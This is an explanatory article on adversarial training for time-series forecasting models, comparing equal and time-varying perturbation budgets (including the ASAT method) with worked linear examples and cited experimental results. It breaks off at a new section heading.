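# Adversarial training for time series forecasting: how large a perturbation to allow at each time step

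## Forecasting, adversarial training and perturbation budgets

Adversarial training fits a predictive model to inputs that the trainer has altered, within a set limit, to make the model err. Researchers developed it for image classifiers, which can be fooled by tiny changes to the pixels, and later applied it to models that forecast time series, which are measurements ordered in time, such as daily electricity use or share prices. The usual limit also comes from image recognition and allows the same size of change in every coordinate of the input. In a time series, the coordinates are successive time steps, and some usually matter more to the forecast than others. Several proposals therefore let the limit vary over time.

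### Forecasting from a window of past values

A forecasting model takes a run of recent values, the lookback window, and estimates the values that follow. Each position in the window is a time step, and the number of future values to predict is the forecast horizon. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) describes how to turn a single long series into a training set by sliding the window along one step at a time and pairing each window with the values right after it. A series of T values gives T − L − H + 1 pairs for a window of length L and a horizon of H. For example, a year of daily readings with a 30-day window and a 7-day horizon gives 329 pairs. Neighbouring windows overlap almost entirely, so the same reading appears in up to 30 of them, at a different position each time.

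Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower a loss. This is commonly the mean squared error, the squared difference between forecast and outcome averaged over the horizon. Longer windows do not always help. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta (2024) used a recurrent neural network to predict a household's daily power use. The root mean squared error on test data rose from 0.32 with a three-day window to 0.55 with a fifteen-day window. The researchers attribute this partly to the network's difficulty in handling long sequences and partly to older days adding little information about the seasonal pattern.

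The simplest forecaster is an autoregression. *ARIMA models*, a chapter of OTexts' online forecasting textbook, defines it as a linear combination of past values of the variable. For example, if a window of four steps has the values (1, 2, 2, 4), oldest first, and the model's weights are (0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6), the forecast for the next value is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 2.4 = 3.1. If the true value is 3.6, the squared error is 0.5² = 0.25.

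### Perturbations and budgets

A perturbation δ is a list of changes, one for each input coordinate, that an attacker or trainer adds to the window. The perturbation budget is the set of allowed perturbations. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) use this set to define an attacker's power formally. For images, they wanted the set to capture which pictures look alike to a person, a criterion that does not carry over directly to meter readings.

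Most budgets consist of a size limit ε and a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of δ as a whole. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change at any coordinate, so an L-infinity budget lets every time step move by up to ε, regardless of the changes at other steps. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so under an L2 budget a large change at one step leaves less room for changes at the others. With two time steps, the allowed perturbations fill a square under L-infinity and a circle under L2. Su and colleagues call L-infinity the most common choice. Under both norms, swapping the changes at the oldest and newest steps does not change the size of δ, unless one rescales the budget coordinate by coordinate.

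A value of ε means little unless we know how the data was scaled. Krishan and colleagues scaled the household power data to a range of 0 to 1 and a second dataset of hard-disk sensor readings to a range of 0 to 255. A change of 0.1 is 10% of the first range but only about 0.04% of the second.

### Finding the worst perturbation

Finding a damaging perturbation requires knowing how the loss changes with each input value. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives this rate of change for each time step. For a linear model with squared error, the gradient is twice the signed error (forecast minus truth) times the weights. In the example, this is 2 × (−0.5) × (0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6) = (−0.1, −0.1, −0.2, −0.6). The entries are negative because the forecast is already too low, and lowering any past value lowers it further.

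Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, which moves every coordinate by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

δ = ε × sign(gradient)

With an L-infinity budget of 0.1 at every time step, the window becomes (0.9, 1.9, 1.9, 3.9), the forecast falls to 3.0, and the squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.36. Although all four steps move by the same amount, the newest accounts for 0.06 of the fall in the forecast and the oldest for 0.01.

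The L2 version keeps the relative sizes of the gradient entries and scales the whole vector to length ε. Most of the change then falls on the most recent time step, even though the budget weights all steps equally.

| Budget | Perturbation, oldest step first | Forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 3.1 | 0.25 |
| L-infinity, ε = 0.1 | (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | 3.0 | 0.36 |
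| L2, ε = 0.1 | (−0.015, −0.015, −0.031, −0.093) | 3.035 | 0.32 |

For linear models these are the true worst cases. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) shows that the worst squared error is exactly (|error| + ε × ‖w‖\*)², where w is the vector of weights and ‖w‖\* is their size in the dual norm. For an L-infinity budget, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1.0 here, so the worst squared error is (0.5 + 0.1 × 1.0)² = 0.36, as before. For an L2 budget, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of the weights, about 0.65 here.

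The formula also shows that a forecaster is more fragile when the absolute values of its weights have a larger sum. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that when the input has many coordinates, many small changes, each aligned with its weight, can add up to a large change in the output. This does not happen in a model that averages past values, because its weights are positive and sum to 1 however long the window is. It can happen when the weights have mixed signs. For example, the weights (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 1.5) also sum to 1, but their absolute values sum to 3, so the same budget of 0.1 could move the forecast by 0.3.

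In a neural network, the gradient changes as the input changes, so a single large step can miss the worst point. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and projects the perturbation back into the budget after each one. For an L-infinity budget, this means clipping every coordinate to the range from −ε to ε. In the worked example, with steps of 0.04 starting from zero, each coordinate goes to −0.04, then −0.08, then −0.12, which is clipped to −0.1. Because the model in the example is linear, the signs of its gradient stay the same, and a single step of 0.1 would reach the same point.

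Mądry and colleagues start the procedure from a random point inside the budget. They restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images, found that the final losses clustered tightly, and concluded that other attacks relying on gradients would be unlikely to do much better. They did not rule out rare, worse points. Measured accuracy also depends on the strength of the search. One of their networks, trained to resist attack on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, classified 56.1% of the images correctly under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of projected gradient descent and 45.8% under twenty, all with the same budget. An adversarial error (the error on inputs perturbed within a stated budget) found by such a search is therefore a lower bound on the true worst case.

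### Adversarial training and its two aims

Adversarial training puts this search inside the fitting of the model. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ in the budget of loss(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here f is the model, θ its parameters, x an input window and y the true outcome. The inner maximisation attacks the current model, and the outer minimisation changes the parameters to reduce the worst loss within the budget. In practice the trainer alternates between the two, running the attack on each batch and then updating the parameters on the perturbed inputs as if they were ordinary data. Some versions also train on the original inputs; Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the losses on the original and perturbed inputs.

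For the linear forecaster, training against an L-infinity budget means minimising the average of (|error| + ε × sum of absolute weights)². This penalises large weights even when they fit the data well. Ribeiro and colleagues show that the solutions closely resemble those of the lasso, a standard regression method that penalises the sum of absolute weights and sets many of them to zero. L2 budgets give something close to ridge regression, which penalises squared weights. If ε is large enough, the loss is lowest when every weight is zero and the forecaster ignores the input.

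This resemblance helps to explain why people use adversarial training for two purposes. One is to defend against an attacker who can tamper with the inputs. Krishan and colleagues attacked their forecasters with the fast gradient sign method and an iterated form of it, and reported that defences including adversarial training cut the root mean squared error by 72% on the household data and 95% on the hard-disk data. The other purpose is to lower the clean error, which is the error on new, unaltered inputs, by using the perturbations as a penalty against overfitting. In *ASAT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) propose Adaptively Scaled Adversarial Training for time series mainly to improve generalisation, and treat robustness to attack as a further benefit.

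Adversarial training sometimes improves both accuracy on unaltered data and robustness to attack. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to lower a network's clean error from 0.94% to 0.84%, and in a larger version of the network the error on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But greater robustness often comes with lower clean accuracy. On CIFAR10, Mądry and colleagues' large network classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The conflict persists in image recognition. *ExGrad* (2026) includes results for TRADES, a training method with a setting that controls the balance between accuracy and robustness. Adjusting it to favour robustness raised accuracy under a twenty-step attack from 50.23% to 53.12% and lowered clean accuracy from 84.94% to 82.40%.

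Regression, which is closer to forecasting, shows the same conflict, and theory there also offers some guidance on the size of the budget. In *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025) studied a flexible form of regression in which the perturbation acts on a transformed version of the input. To keep clean error low, they recommend a budget proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, so a hundred times more data calls for a tenth of the budget. For defence, they suggest a fixed budget proportional to the attacker's, since collecting more training data does not weaken the attacker.

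Their results on the Abalone benchmark dataset show a trade-off between accuracy on clean data and robustness to strong attacks. Raising the training budget from 0.01 to 0.1 lifted R², the share of variation that the model explains, from 0.18 to 0.30 under a strong L-infinity attack of size 0.1, but cut it from 0.56 to 0.38 on clean data. The smaller budget also did better under a weak attack of size 0.01, with an R² of 0.53 against 0.37. Matching the training budget to the attack does not always give the best defence. In earlier linear experiments by Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, the training budget that gave the best results did not always equal the one used in the test. A scheme for setting budgets in forecasting can therefore reduce clean error but fail as a defence, or the reverse, so evidence that it does one is only weak evidence that it does the other.

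### Non-stationarity

Lowering clean error on new data is harder when the process that generates the data changes. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports that adversarial training with a budget of 0.1, chosen on validation data, improved the accuracy of two audio networks on unaltered recordings. This is somewhat encouraging for forecasting, but the shifts in that study were differences between the training and test recordings, whereas shifts in forecasting happen over time.

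A time series is stationary if its statistical properties do not change over time. Duke University's *Stationarity and differencing* lists the mean, the variance and the autocorrelation (the correlation of the series with its own past values) among these properties. A series is non-stationary if any of them changes.

The level of United States electricity consumption changed when it began to rise after nearly two decades of being essentially flat, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *After more than a decade of little change* (2025). The spread of monthly gas production in Australia, one of the series in the OTexts chapter, grows over the years. Inflation is an example of changing dependence. The Federal Reserve (2024) estimated its persistence, or how strongly past inflation carries over into the present, across a panel of countries. The estimate was 0.33 before the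 pandemic and rose by 0.31 from 2021 onwards.

Forecasting researchers don't all define non-stationarity the same way. In *Non-Stationarity in the Embedding Space of Time Series Foundation Models*, Choi, Shook and Dubrawski (2026) say that recent work conflates it with distribution shift. They distinguish shifts in mean, variance or trend from dependence on the past so strong that a series no longer returns to its average. *Dynamic TMoE* (2026), a forecasting paper, uses a definition closer to a modeller's needs, in which a series is non-stationary if the distribution of future values, given the lookback window, changes over time.

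These definitions can conflict. A random walk, in which each value equals the last one plus noise, drifts without limit and so is not stationary. But the right forecast is always the latest value, so the forecasting rule never needs to change. A rise in persistence does change the rule, and it also changes how far a fixed perturbation budget can move the forecast. Suppose a linear model forecasts inflation using positive weights on past values, and the weights sum to 0.33. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 percentage points can then move the forecast by at most 0.033 points. If the sum rises to 0.64, the maximum rises to 0.064 points.

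## The case for and against equal budgets at every time step

### The symmetry argument

A budget based on an Lp norm (such as L2 or L-infinity) treats all input coordinates as interchangeable. Zhang and colleagues consider this roughly reasonable for images and text. Convolutional networks process every part of a picture in the same way, so no pixel is special in advance, and the dimensions of a word embedding (the numbers that represent a word in a language model) matter about equally. But the positions in a lookback window have fixed meanings, and one of them always holds the newest value. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an unmodified Lp budget is not reasonable for time series, and they propose multiplying the limit ε at each coordinate by a separate scale α. With two coordinates, this turns the square of perturbations allowed under L-infinity into a rectangle, and the circle allowed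 under L2 into an ellipse.

The contrast with images is weaker than this suggests. In *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) divided CIFAR10 images into quarters and trained two networks with a limit of 6/255 in one quarter and 12/255 in the other three. Moving the smaller limit from the bottom right to the upper left raised clean accuracy from 76.77% to 78.00% and accuracy under attack from 46.75% to 47.69%, with the same total budget. These are small differences between two networks, but they suggest that pixels are not interchangeable either. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) argues that ε should also vary from image to image. Knowing that pixels or time steps are not interchangeable does not settle which of them should have the larger limits.

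### Influence, scale and drift

Zhang and colleagues give three reasons for unequal budgets, though they partly merge them. Time steps differ in how much they influence the forecast, in the natural scale of their values, and in how far their distribution will drift after training.

Influence is the easiest to measure. Zhang and colleagues show that for small perturbations, a linear model's sensitivity to a coordinate is roughly proportional to the absolute value of that coordinate's weight. In a neural network, sensitivity is roughly proportional to the average absolute gradient with respect to the coordinate.

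But a step's influence can justify either a larger or a smaller budget, and Zhang and colleagues use both. Their time-dependent scales give the newest step the largest limit and older steps progressively smaller ones, because recent data may be more important. Their adaptive scales shrink as the gradient grows, so an influential step has a smaller limit than a less influential one of the same value. They worry that under an equal budget, the steps with large gradients dominate the rise in the loss, and that the network may overfit to them or fail to learn.

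Whether a change counts as large depends on how much a reading normally varies. Zhang and colleagues make their adaptive scales proportional to the absolute value of the input, which reflects the level of a series rather than its variability. For example, a mains voltage that stays between 229 and 231 volts has a large absolute value but hardly varies.

Drift is the change in a time step's distribution between the training data and later data. Zhang and colleagues use a bound on test error to argue that the ideal perturbation scales would be proportional to drift. Since nobody knows the drift in advance, they assume it is proportional to the absolute value of the input, which means their method doesn't distinguish drift from the size of the input.

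In a single series, drift also depends little on position in the window. Suppose electricity demand rises permanently by 5 units after training. At first, only the newest steps reflect the rise. Once the window has moved past the change, the average at every position is 5 units higher, and an equal budget fits that shift well.

### Budgets from correlations and importance

Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, made a more general case for unequal budgets, using classifiers of tabular data. They wanted training perturbations to resemble realistic attacks. In a German dataset of credit applications, for example, the credit amount and the repayment period have a correlation of 0.62, and perturbing each feature freely would break this relationship.

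Erdemir and colleagues replace the budget ‖δ‖ ≤ ε with ‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε, where Ω is a matrix. If Ω is diagonal, feature i has its own limit, ε divided by the i-th diagonal entry. They set these entries using either the correlation between each feature and the label or Shapley values, which divide a model's prediction among its features according to their contributions. Both methods give more important features larger limits, the opposite of the gradient rule in ASAT.

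They also derive Ω from the covariance of the data, so that a perturbation's size is its Mahalanobis distance. Changes that follow the usual correlations then use little of the budget, and changes that break them use much more. Suppose that two neighbouring time steps each have a variance of 1 and that their correlation is 0.9. Raising both values by 1 gives a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.03, while raising one and lowering the other by 1 gives about 4.47. Setting a separate scale for each step could not distinguish these two perturbations, because both change each step by the same absolute amount.

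Erdemir and colleagues tested the budgets on Windows malware (2,381 features), credit risk (12 features after preprocessing) and Twitter spam (31 features). They matched the average L2 size of the training perturbations across methods, then ran attacks designed for each setting. The table shows the percentage of attacks the networks resisted. The covariance column uses only examples of the class the attacker wants to imitate, such as harmless programs.

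| Task and perturbation size | Equal budget | Label correlation | Shapley values | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware, 11 | 89.3 | 90.0 | 90.3 | 90.9 |
| Credit, 0.3 | 66.4 | 68.0 | 67.6 | 69.0 |
| Spam, 0.3 | 58.3 | 65.0 | 66.5 | 67.9 |
| Spam, 0.7 | 89.6 | 90.7 | 90.5 | 89.1 |

Most of the gains are modest. The credit test used 155 attacked applications, so the largest gain there is about four applications. In the credit and spam rows, the unequal budgets also lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points.

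The covariance budget helped even against ordinary attacks with an equal budget. In one spam test with projected gradient descent, it raised the defence's success rate from 30.5% to 61.8%. Part of this gain probably came from training perturbations that fell outside the equal budget. When Erdemir and colleagues forced every perturbation to satisfy both budgets, the rate was 47.9%, still well above 30.5%, so the shape of the budget seems to matter as well as how far it extends.

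### What an attacker can change

A defender needs a budget that reflects what the attacker can do, which can't be determined from the model's weights. In the malware experiments, for example, the attacks add bytes to a malicious program without breaking it, which alters only three groups of features. Erdemir and colleagues trained one network with a mask that confined perturbations to those groups. At the largest perturbation size, this network resisted 95.8% of attacks, compared with 88.4% for the equal budget and at most 89.7% for the budgets based on importance or covariance. The mask did best on average at every size except the smallest, where it trailed by 0.1 points.

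The mask required knowing the type of attack in advance, and it did not help against every variant. At a perturbation size of 6.7, attacks that pad a file with harmless text evaded the masked network about 7.1% of the time and the equal-budget network about 5.9% of the time.

In forecasting, what an attacker can change depends on what they can access. Someone who took over an electricity meter two hours ago can falsify the two newest hourly readings by any amount within the meter's range, but can't change earlier ones. Someone who can edit an archive may be able to change only old readings.

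A budget that depends on a reading's age is also inconsistent across overlapping windows. Su and colleagues point out that these windows share readings, so an attack should change a given reading by the same amount in all of them. If the limit is 0.1 at the newest step and 0.01 at the oldest, a reading falsified by 0.1 is within the budget when it is the newest in the window but exceeds it when it is the oldest, even though its value hasn't changed.

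Attackers care which inputs the model is sensitive to, but they can use this to guide their search without changing the budget. Shirian and Vadaei (2026) did this in *Don't Waste the Noise*, which studies attacks on image classifiers. They fixed a total budget and a cap for each pixel, drawing the caps independently of the model's gradients. They then rewarded the attack for changing pixels with above-average gradients. Across ten combinations of model and dataset, its success rate was 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points higher than that of the best of three standard attacks under the same limits. In separate comparisons, a specialised attack for this type of total budget was still stronger.

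### Small limits on influential steps

Using sensitivity to set the training budget can leave a model exposed. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, proved a result for linear regression that explains why. Suppose that an adversary can alter the values of feature i, taken across the whole training set, by a Euclidean length of at most c_i. Minimising the worst-case error is then the same as minimising this:

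ordinary error + sum over i of c_i × |weight i|

The limit on each feature acts as a penalty on its weight, so a small limit at an influential step does little to reduce the model's reliance on that step.

To show the size of the effect, the table compares three training budgets, each with a maximum limit of 0.1, for the linear forecaster from the earlier worked example, which has weights (0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6). The last two columns give the largest fall in the forecast that each budget allows, in total and through the newest step alone.

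| Training budget | Limits, oldest step first | Total fall | Newest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Proportional to weight | 0.017, 0.017, 0.033, 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Inversely proportional to weight | 0.1, 0.1, 0.05, 0.017 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

An attacker who can change every step by 0.1 can lower the forecast by 0.10, however the model was trained. Training under the inverse rule prepares the model for less than half of this drop, and for only a sixth of the part caused by the newest step. Raising ε until the total drop allowed in training reaches 0.10 gives limits of 0.25, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.042. The last of these is for the newest step, and it is still less than half of the 0.1 that the attacker can use there.

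The last four limits, 0.25, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.042, also define the largest box in which this forecaster's output moves by at most 0.10. Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, searched for the equivalent region for a classifier, which is the largest region around an input in which its answer provably stays the same, with a separate limit for each feature. Limits that shrink as the gradient grows therefore describe the perturbations a model already tolerates, which may be very different from those it will face.

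Experiments on images support keeping the full limit on influential coordinates. PART, a method from Zhang, Liu and colleagues, finds the regions that most affect a classifier's output, keeps a limit of 8/255 there and lowers it to 7/255 elsewhere. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, clean accuracy rose from 91.06% to 93.14%, and accuracy under a twenty-step attack rose from 49.83% to 50.34%. On CIFAR10, clean accuracy rose by 0.84 points, while accuracy under attack barely changed. Some of the gain in clean accuracy may come from the lower average limit.

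The exposure may be less serious in forecasting than the linear example suggests. Zhang and colleagues found that ASAT and equal budgets gave about the same robustness on trading volumes.

### What standardising removes

Modellers usually standardise their inputs by subtracting each variable's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes the most obvious differences of scale, such as those between a share price in yen and a volume in thousands of shares, but Erdemir and colleagues note that standardised features can still have different ranges.

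Once a variable is standardised, there is little reason to vary its perturbation limit by position alone. Almost every reading appears at every position as the window slides along the series, so the typical spread is nearly the same at the oldest step as at the newest. Spread still differs within individual windows, for example between quiet nights and busy afternoons, or before and after a jump in volatility. The limit could in principle follow these differences if its scale were computed for each example instead of fixed by position.

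Standardising also changes what the absolute value of an input means, because a reading equal to the mean becomes zero. Limits proportional to the absolute value would then allow almost no change to readings near the mean and the largest changes to unusual readings.

### The reply when the aim is lower clean error

Since ASAT is meant mainly to lower clean error, its budget doesn't have to match what a real attacker could do. In that case, the result of Xu and colleagues supports unequal limits, because an equal budget penalizes every weight equally and so shrinks the useful ones along with the useless ones.

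The lasso, which L-infinity adversarial training closely resembles, gives a simple example of this. When the inputs are uncorrelated and standardised, the lasso subtracts the penalty from the size of each weight, stopping at zero. Suppose ordinary regression gives weights of (0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6), ordered from the oldest time step to the newest, and the first two are pure noise. An equal penalty of 0.1 gives (0, 0, 0.1, 0.5), which removes the noise but also cuts the newest weight by a sixth. Penalties of 0.1, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.017, as in the inverse rule, give (0, 0, 0.15, 0.583), which also removes the noise but keeps the useful weights closer to their original values. Real time steps are correlated, so the effect will rarely be this clear.

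Statistical theory supports the same idea. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation* (2024) proves that standard adversarial training can select the wrong set of variables no matter how much data it has. As the sample grows, an adaptive version can select the right set with probability approaching 1, and its estimates can also be asymptotically unbiased, meaning that their systematic shrinkage becomes negligible.

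Zhang and colleagues defend adaptive scales on different grounds. They expect smaller limits at high-gradient steps to reduce overfitting to those steps. In the linear case, however, smaller limits weaken the penalty for relying on those steps, and the benefit comes from the stronger penalty for relying on all the others. The benefit therefore depends on whether the gradients identify the steps that matter. If a half-trained network relies on a chance pattern at some old step, the gradient there is large, so the inverse rule sets a small limit and training does less to correct the mistake. PART also depends on the model's measure of importance. Zhang, Liu and colleagues use equal budgets for the first 20 of its 80 passes through the data because a classifier may identify the important pixels badly early in training.

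## How time-dependent and adaptive scales are computed

Zhang and colleagues proposed two ways of setting the scales. The first version of ASAT, presented at a workshop in 2021, fixed each scale in advance according to the age of the time step. The later version, published in the journal *Neurocomputing* in 2023, adapts the scales to individual examples, and the name ASAT now refers to this method. Both versions use the same rescaled budget and the same kind of attack.

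### The rescaled budget

An equal budget contains every perturbation with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. To give each time step its own limit, Zhang and colleagues divide the change at each step by that step's scale before measuring the size of the whole perturbation:

‖δ/α‖ ≤ ε

Here δ/α is the list of ratios δᵢ/αᵢ. Under the L-infinity norm, each ratio can be at most ε in absolute value, so step i can move by up to αᵢε in either direction, and the cube of allowed perturbations becomes a box with sides of length 2αᵢε. Under the L2 norm, the squared ratios can sum to at most ε², so the ball becomes an ellipsoid that extends αᵢε from its centre along axis i. Step i can move by the full αᵢε only if no other step changes.

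Zhang and colleagues' budget is that of Erdemir and colleagues with a diagonal matrix Ω whose entries are 1/αᵢ, but the two groups normalise it differently. Zhang and colleagues set the largest scale to 1, so no limit exceeds ε and the budget lies inside the one that allows ε at every step. When Erdemir and colleagues derive the entries of Ω from correlations or Shapley values, they divide them by their Euclidean length. Every entry is then at most 1, so no limit falls below ε. The same ε can therefore allow much more perturbation in their scheme, and comparing budgets at the same ε mixes the effect of their shape with that of their size.

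### The gradient step

For a small perturbation, the rise in the loss is approximately the sum of δᵢgᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient at step i. Each term equals (δᵢ/αᵢ) × (αᵢgᵢ), which turns the problem into an ordinary attack in new units. The ratios δᵢ/αᵢ must stay within an ordinary cube or ball of size ε, and the gradient with respect to each ratio is αᵢgᵢ. The best perturbation is the usual one for this new gradient, converted back by multiplying each entry by αᵢ:

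- L-infinity: δᵢ = ε × αᵢ × sign(gᵢ)
- L2: δᵢ = ε × αᵢ² × gᵢ / ‖αg‖

Zhang and colleagues use Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on sums of products, to prove that no other perturbation within the budget raises the approximate loss more.

The L2 formula squares the scale because the scale is applied twice, once to the gradient when converting to the new units and once to the result when converting back. In the running example, the L2 attack with equal scales changes the oldest step a sixth as much as the newest. Halving the oldest step's scale would divide that fraction by four, to a twenty-fourth.

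### Returning to the budget

Clipping each change to the range from −αᵢε to αᵢε projects a perturbation back into the box by moving it to the nearest allowed point. For the ellipsoid, Zhang and colleagues multiply the whole perturbation by ε/‖δ/α‖ if ‖δ/α‖ exceeds ε. This shrinks it to the ellipsoid's surface, but usually not to the nearest point.

Finding the nearest point takes more work. *Algorithms for Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality for Certain Hamilton-Jacobi Equations* (2016), a paper on numerical methods for control problems, multiplies each coordinate by dᵢ²/(dᵢ² + μ), where dᵢ is how far the ellipsoid extends along that axis (here αᵢε). Coordinates with small limits therefore shrink the most. There is no simple formula for μ, so the algorithm finds it with Newton's method, which solves equations by repeated approximation.

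Suppose two time steps have scales of 0.5 and 1, ε is 0.1, and an attack has changed the value at each by 0.1. Shrinking both changes towards zero by the same factor leaves about 0.045 at each step. The nearest allowed point is about (0.036, 0.069), which keeps more of the change at the step with the larger limit.

The shortcut can be justified because dividing the perturbation δ by the scale α turns the ellipsoid into a ball. For a point outside a ball, shrinking it towards the centre until it reaches the surface gives the nearest point of the ball. Zhang and colleagues also compute the gradient step in these rescaled units, so their L2 attack is ordinary projected gradient descent on δ/α.

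Erdemir and colleagues shrink perturbations in the same way but take their steps along the unscaled gradient. When an attack on a linear forecaster starts from zero perturbation, the resulting perturbation is parallel to that gradient and is generally not the worst one in the ellipsoid. In the running example, with scales of (0.343, 0.49, 0.7, 1), this perturbation lowers the forecast by 0.056, while the worst allowed one lowers it by 0.062.

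### The ASAT algorithm

With the step and the projection in place, the training procedure runs as follows:

1. Initialise the network's parameters θ.
2. Draw a batch of training examples.
3. For each example, set the perturbation δ₀ to zero and compute the loss on the unaltered window.
4. Compute the gradient at the current perturbed window, and use the closed-form solution to take a step of size τ (that is, with τ in place of ε).
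5. Add this step to the perturbation, project the result into the rescaled budget, and compute the loss there.
6. Repeat lines 4 and 5 until the attack has taken K steps.
7. Average the K + 1 losses over the steps and the batch, and update θ once to lower the average.
8. Return to line 2 until training ends.

In the workshop version, Zhang and colleagues used three attack steps, each of size ε/2. Starting from zero, an L-infinity attack on a linear model reaches half the limit on the first step and the full limit on the second. The third step overshoots and is projected back to the limit. With an equal budget of 0.1 in the running example, the loss is 0.25 at the start and 0.3025, 0.36 and 0.36 after the three steps. The training loss is the average of these four values, 0.318, which is below the worst-case loss of 0.36 that the standard min-max problem would use.

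The averaging comes from *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), which used adversarial training to improve language models. Each attack step already requires a pass through the network to compute the gradient with respect to the input. The same pass can supply the gradient with respect to the parameters with almost no extra computation, so there is little reason to discard it. Zhu and colleagues also expected a network trained on perturbations of several sizes to generalise better than one trained on a single size. Their method raised the score of the language model BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests.

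ASAT computes its average slightly differently from Zhu and colleagues. They start from a random perturbation and average K losses, leaving out the clean loss and the loss at the final perturbation. ASAT starts from zero and includes both, which takes one more pass. With K = 1, ASAT gives the clean and perturbed losses equal weight, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' version of adversarial training. With K = 3, the clean loss makes up a quarter of the average.

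### Scales fixed by age

For time-dependent scales, Zhang and colleagues number the time steps backwards, so that t = 1 is the newest and t = T the oldest. They assume that recent data may matter more, so the scale starts at 1 and never rises with age. They tried two rules:

- Linear decay: α(t) = 1 − (1 − γ) × (t − 1)/(T − 1)
- Exponential decay: α(t) = γ^(t − 1)

The constant γ is the scale of the oldest step in linear decay and the ratio between the scales of neighbouring steps in exponential decay. In both cases, setting γ to 1 gives every time step the same budget. Zhang and colleagues used simple functions with a single constant because each additional constant would increase the computation needed for tuning.

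For linear decay, the experiments used values of γ from 0.01 to 0.03, which allow almost no change at the oldest step. For exponential decay, they used 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. At 0.7, the scale halves about every two steps and falls to 0.02 by the twelfth. At 0.9, it halves about every six or seven steps and is still 0.31 at the twelfth.

An input's age can be counted in more than one way when the inputs are not one continuous run. The models of Zhang and colleagues forecast share-trading volume from the 12 latest time slots and from the same slot on each of the previous 20 trading days. Age is counted separately in each group, so the latest slot and yesterday's matching slot both have t = 1 and a scale of 1. In the hourly data, yesterday's matching slot is also one of the 12 latest slots, so the same reading enters the model twice, once with the full limit and once with a smaller one.

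### Scales computed from values and gradients

The adaptive rule does not use age. It computes a ratio for each input and divides by the largest ratio in the example:

αᵢ = (|xᵢ|/|gᵢ|) / max over j of (|xⱼ|/|gⱼ|)

The factor |xᵢ| is a proxy for the drift that Zhang and colleagues want the scales to match, and the factor 1/|gᵢ| is meant to stop a few sensitive inputs from dominating the attack. Under an equal L-infinity budget, step i adds about ε|gᵢ| to the loss. Under the adaptive rule it adds about εαᵢ|gᵢ|, which is proportional to |xᵢ| because the gradient cancels. If all the values in a window were equal, every step would contribute equally.

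For a linear forecaster with squared error, the forecast error multiplies every gradient by the same factor, so it cancels too. The scales then depend on the window's values and the model's weights, but not on the forecast error. In a neural network, the pattern of gradients can differ between examples, so the scales can change even between windows with similar values.

The rule has no γ to tune and needs little extra computation, because the first attack step already requires the gradient at the unaltered window.

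### The four-step example

In the running example, the window is (1, 2, 2, 4) and the absolute gradients are (0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6), so the ratios |xᵢ|/|gᵢ| are 10, 20, 10 and 6.67. Dividing each ratio by the largest, 20, gives the adaptive scales. The table compares the rules under an L-infinity budget with ε = 0.1.

| Rule | Scales, oldest step first | Total fall in forecast | Fall due to newest step | Squared error |
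|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal budget | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.360 |
| Linear decay, γ = 0.01 | 0.01, 0.34, 0.67, 1 | 0.077 | 0.060 | 0.333 |
| Exponential decay, γ = 0.7 | 0.343, 0.49, 0.7, 1 | 0.082 | 0.060 | 0.339 |
| Adaptive | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.333 | 0.045 | 0.020 | 0.297 |

The newest step has the largest limit under both decay rules and the smallest under the adaptive rule. It still contributes more than any other step to the adaptive attack because its value is the largest. Its share of the total fall is 44% under the adaptive rule, compared with 60% under the equal budget and 73% under exponential decay.

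Part of the difference between the losses comes from the smaller overall budgets. To lower the forecast by 0.10, as the equal budget does, exponential decay needs an ε of about 0.121 and the adaptive rule about 0.222. From the oldest step to the newest, the limits are then (0.042, 0.060, 0.085, 0.121) for exponential decay and (0.111, 0.222, 0.111, 0.074) for the adaptive rule. Even with the effect on the forecast matched, the adaptive rule lets the second-oldest step move three times as far as the newest.

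### Why the two rules disagree

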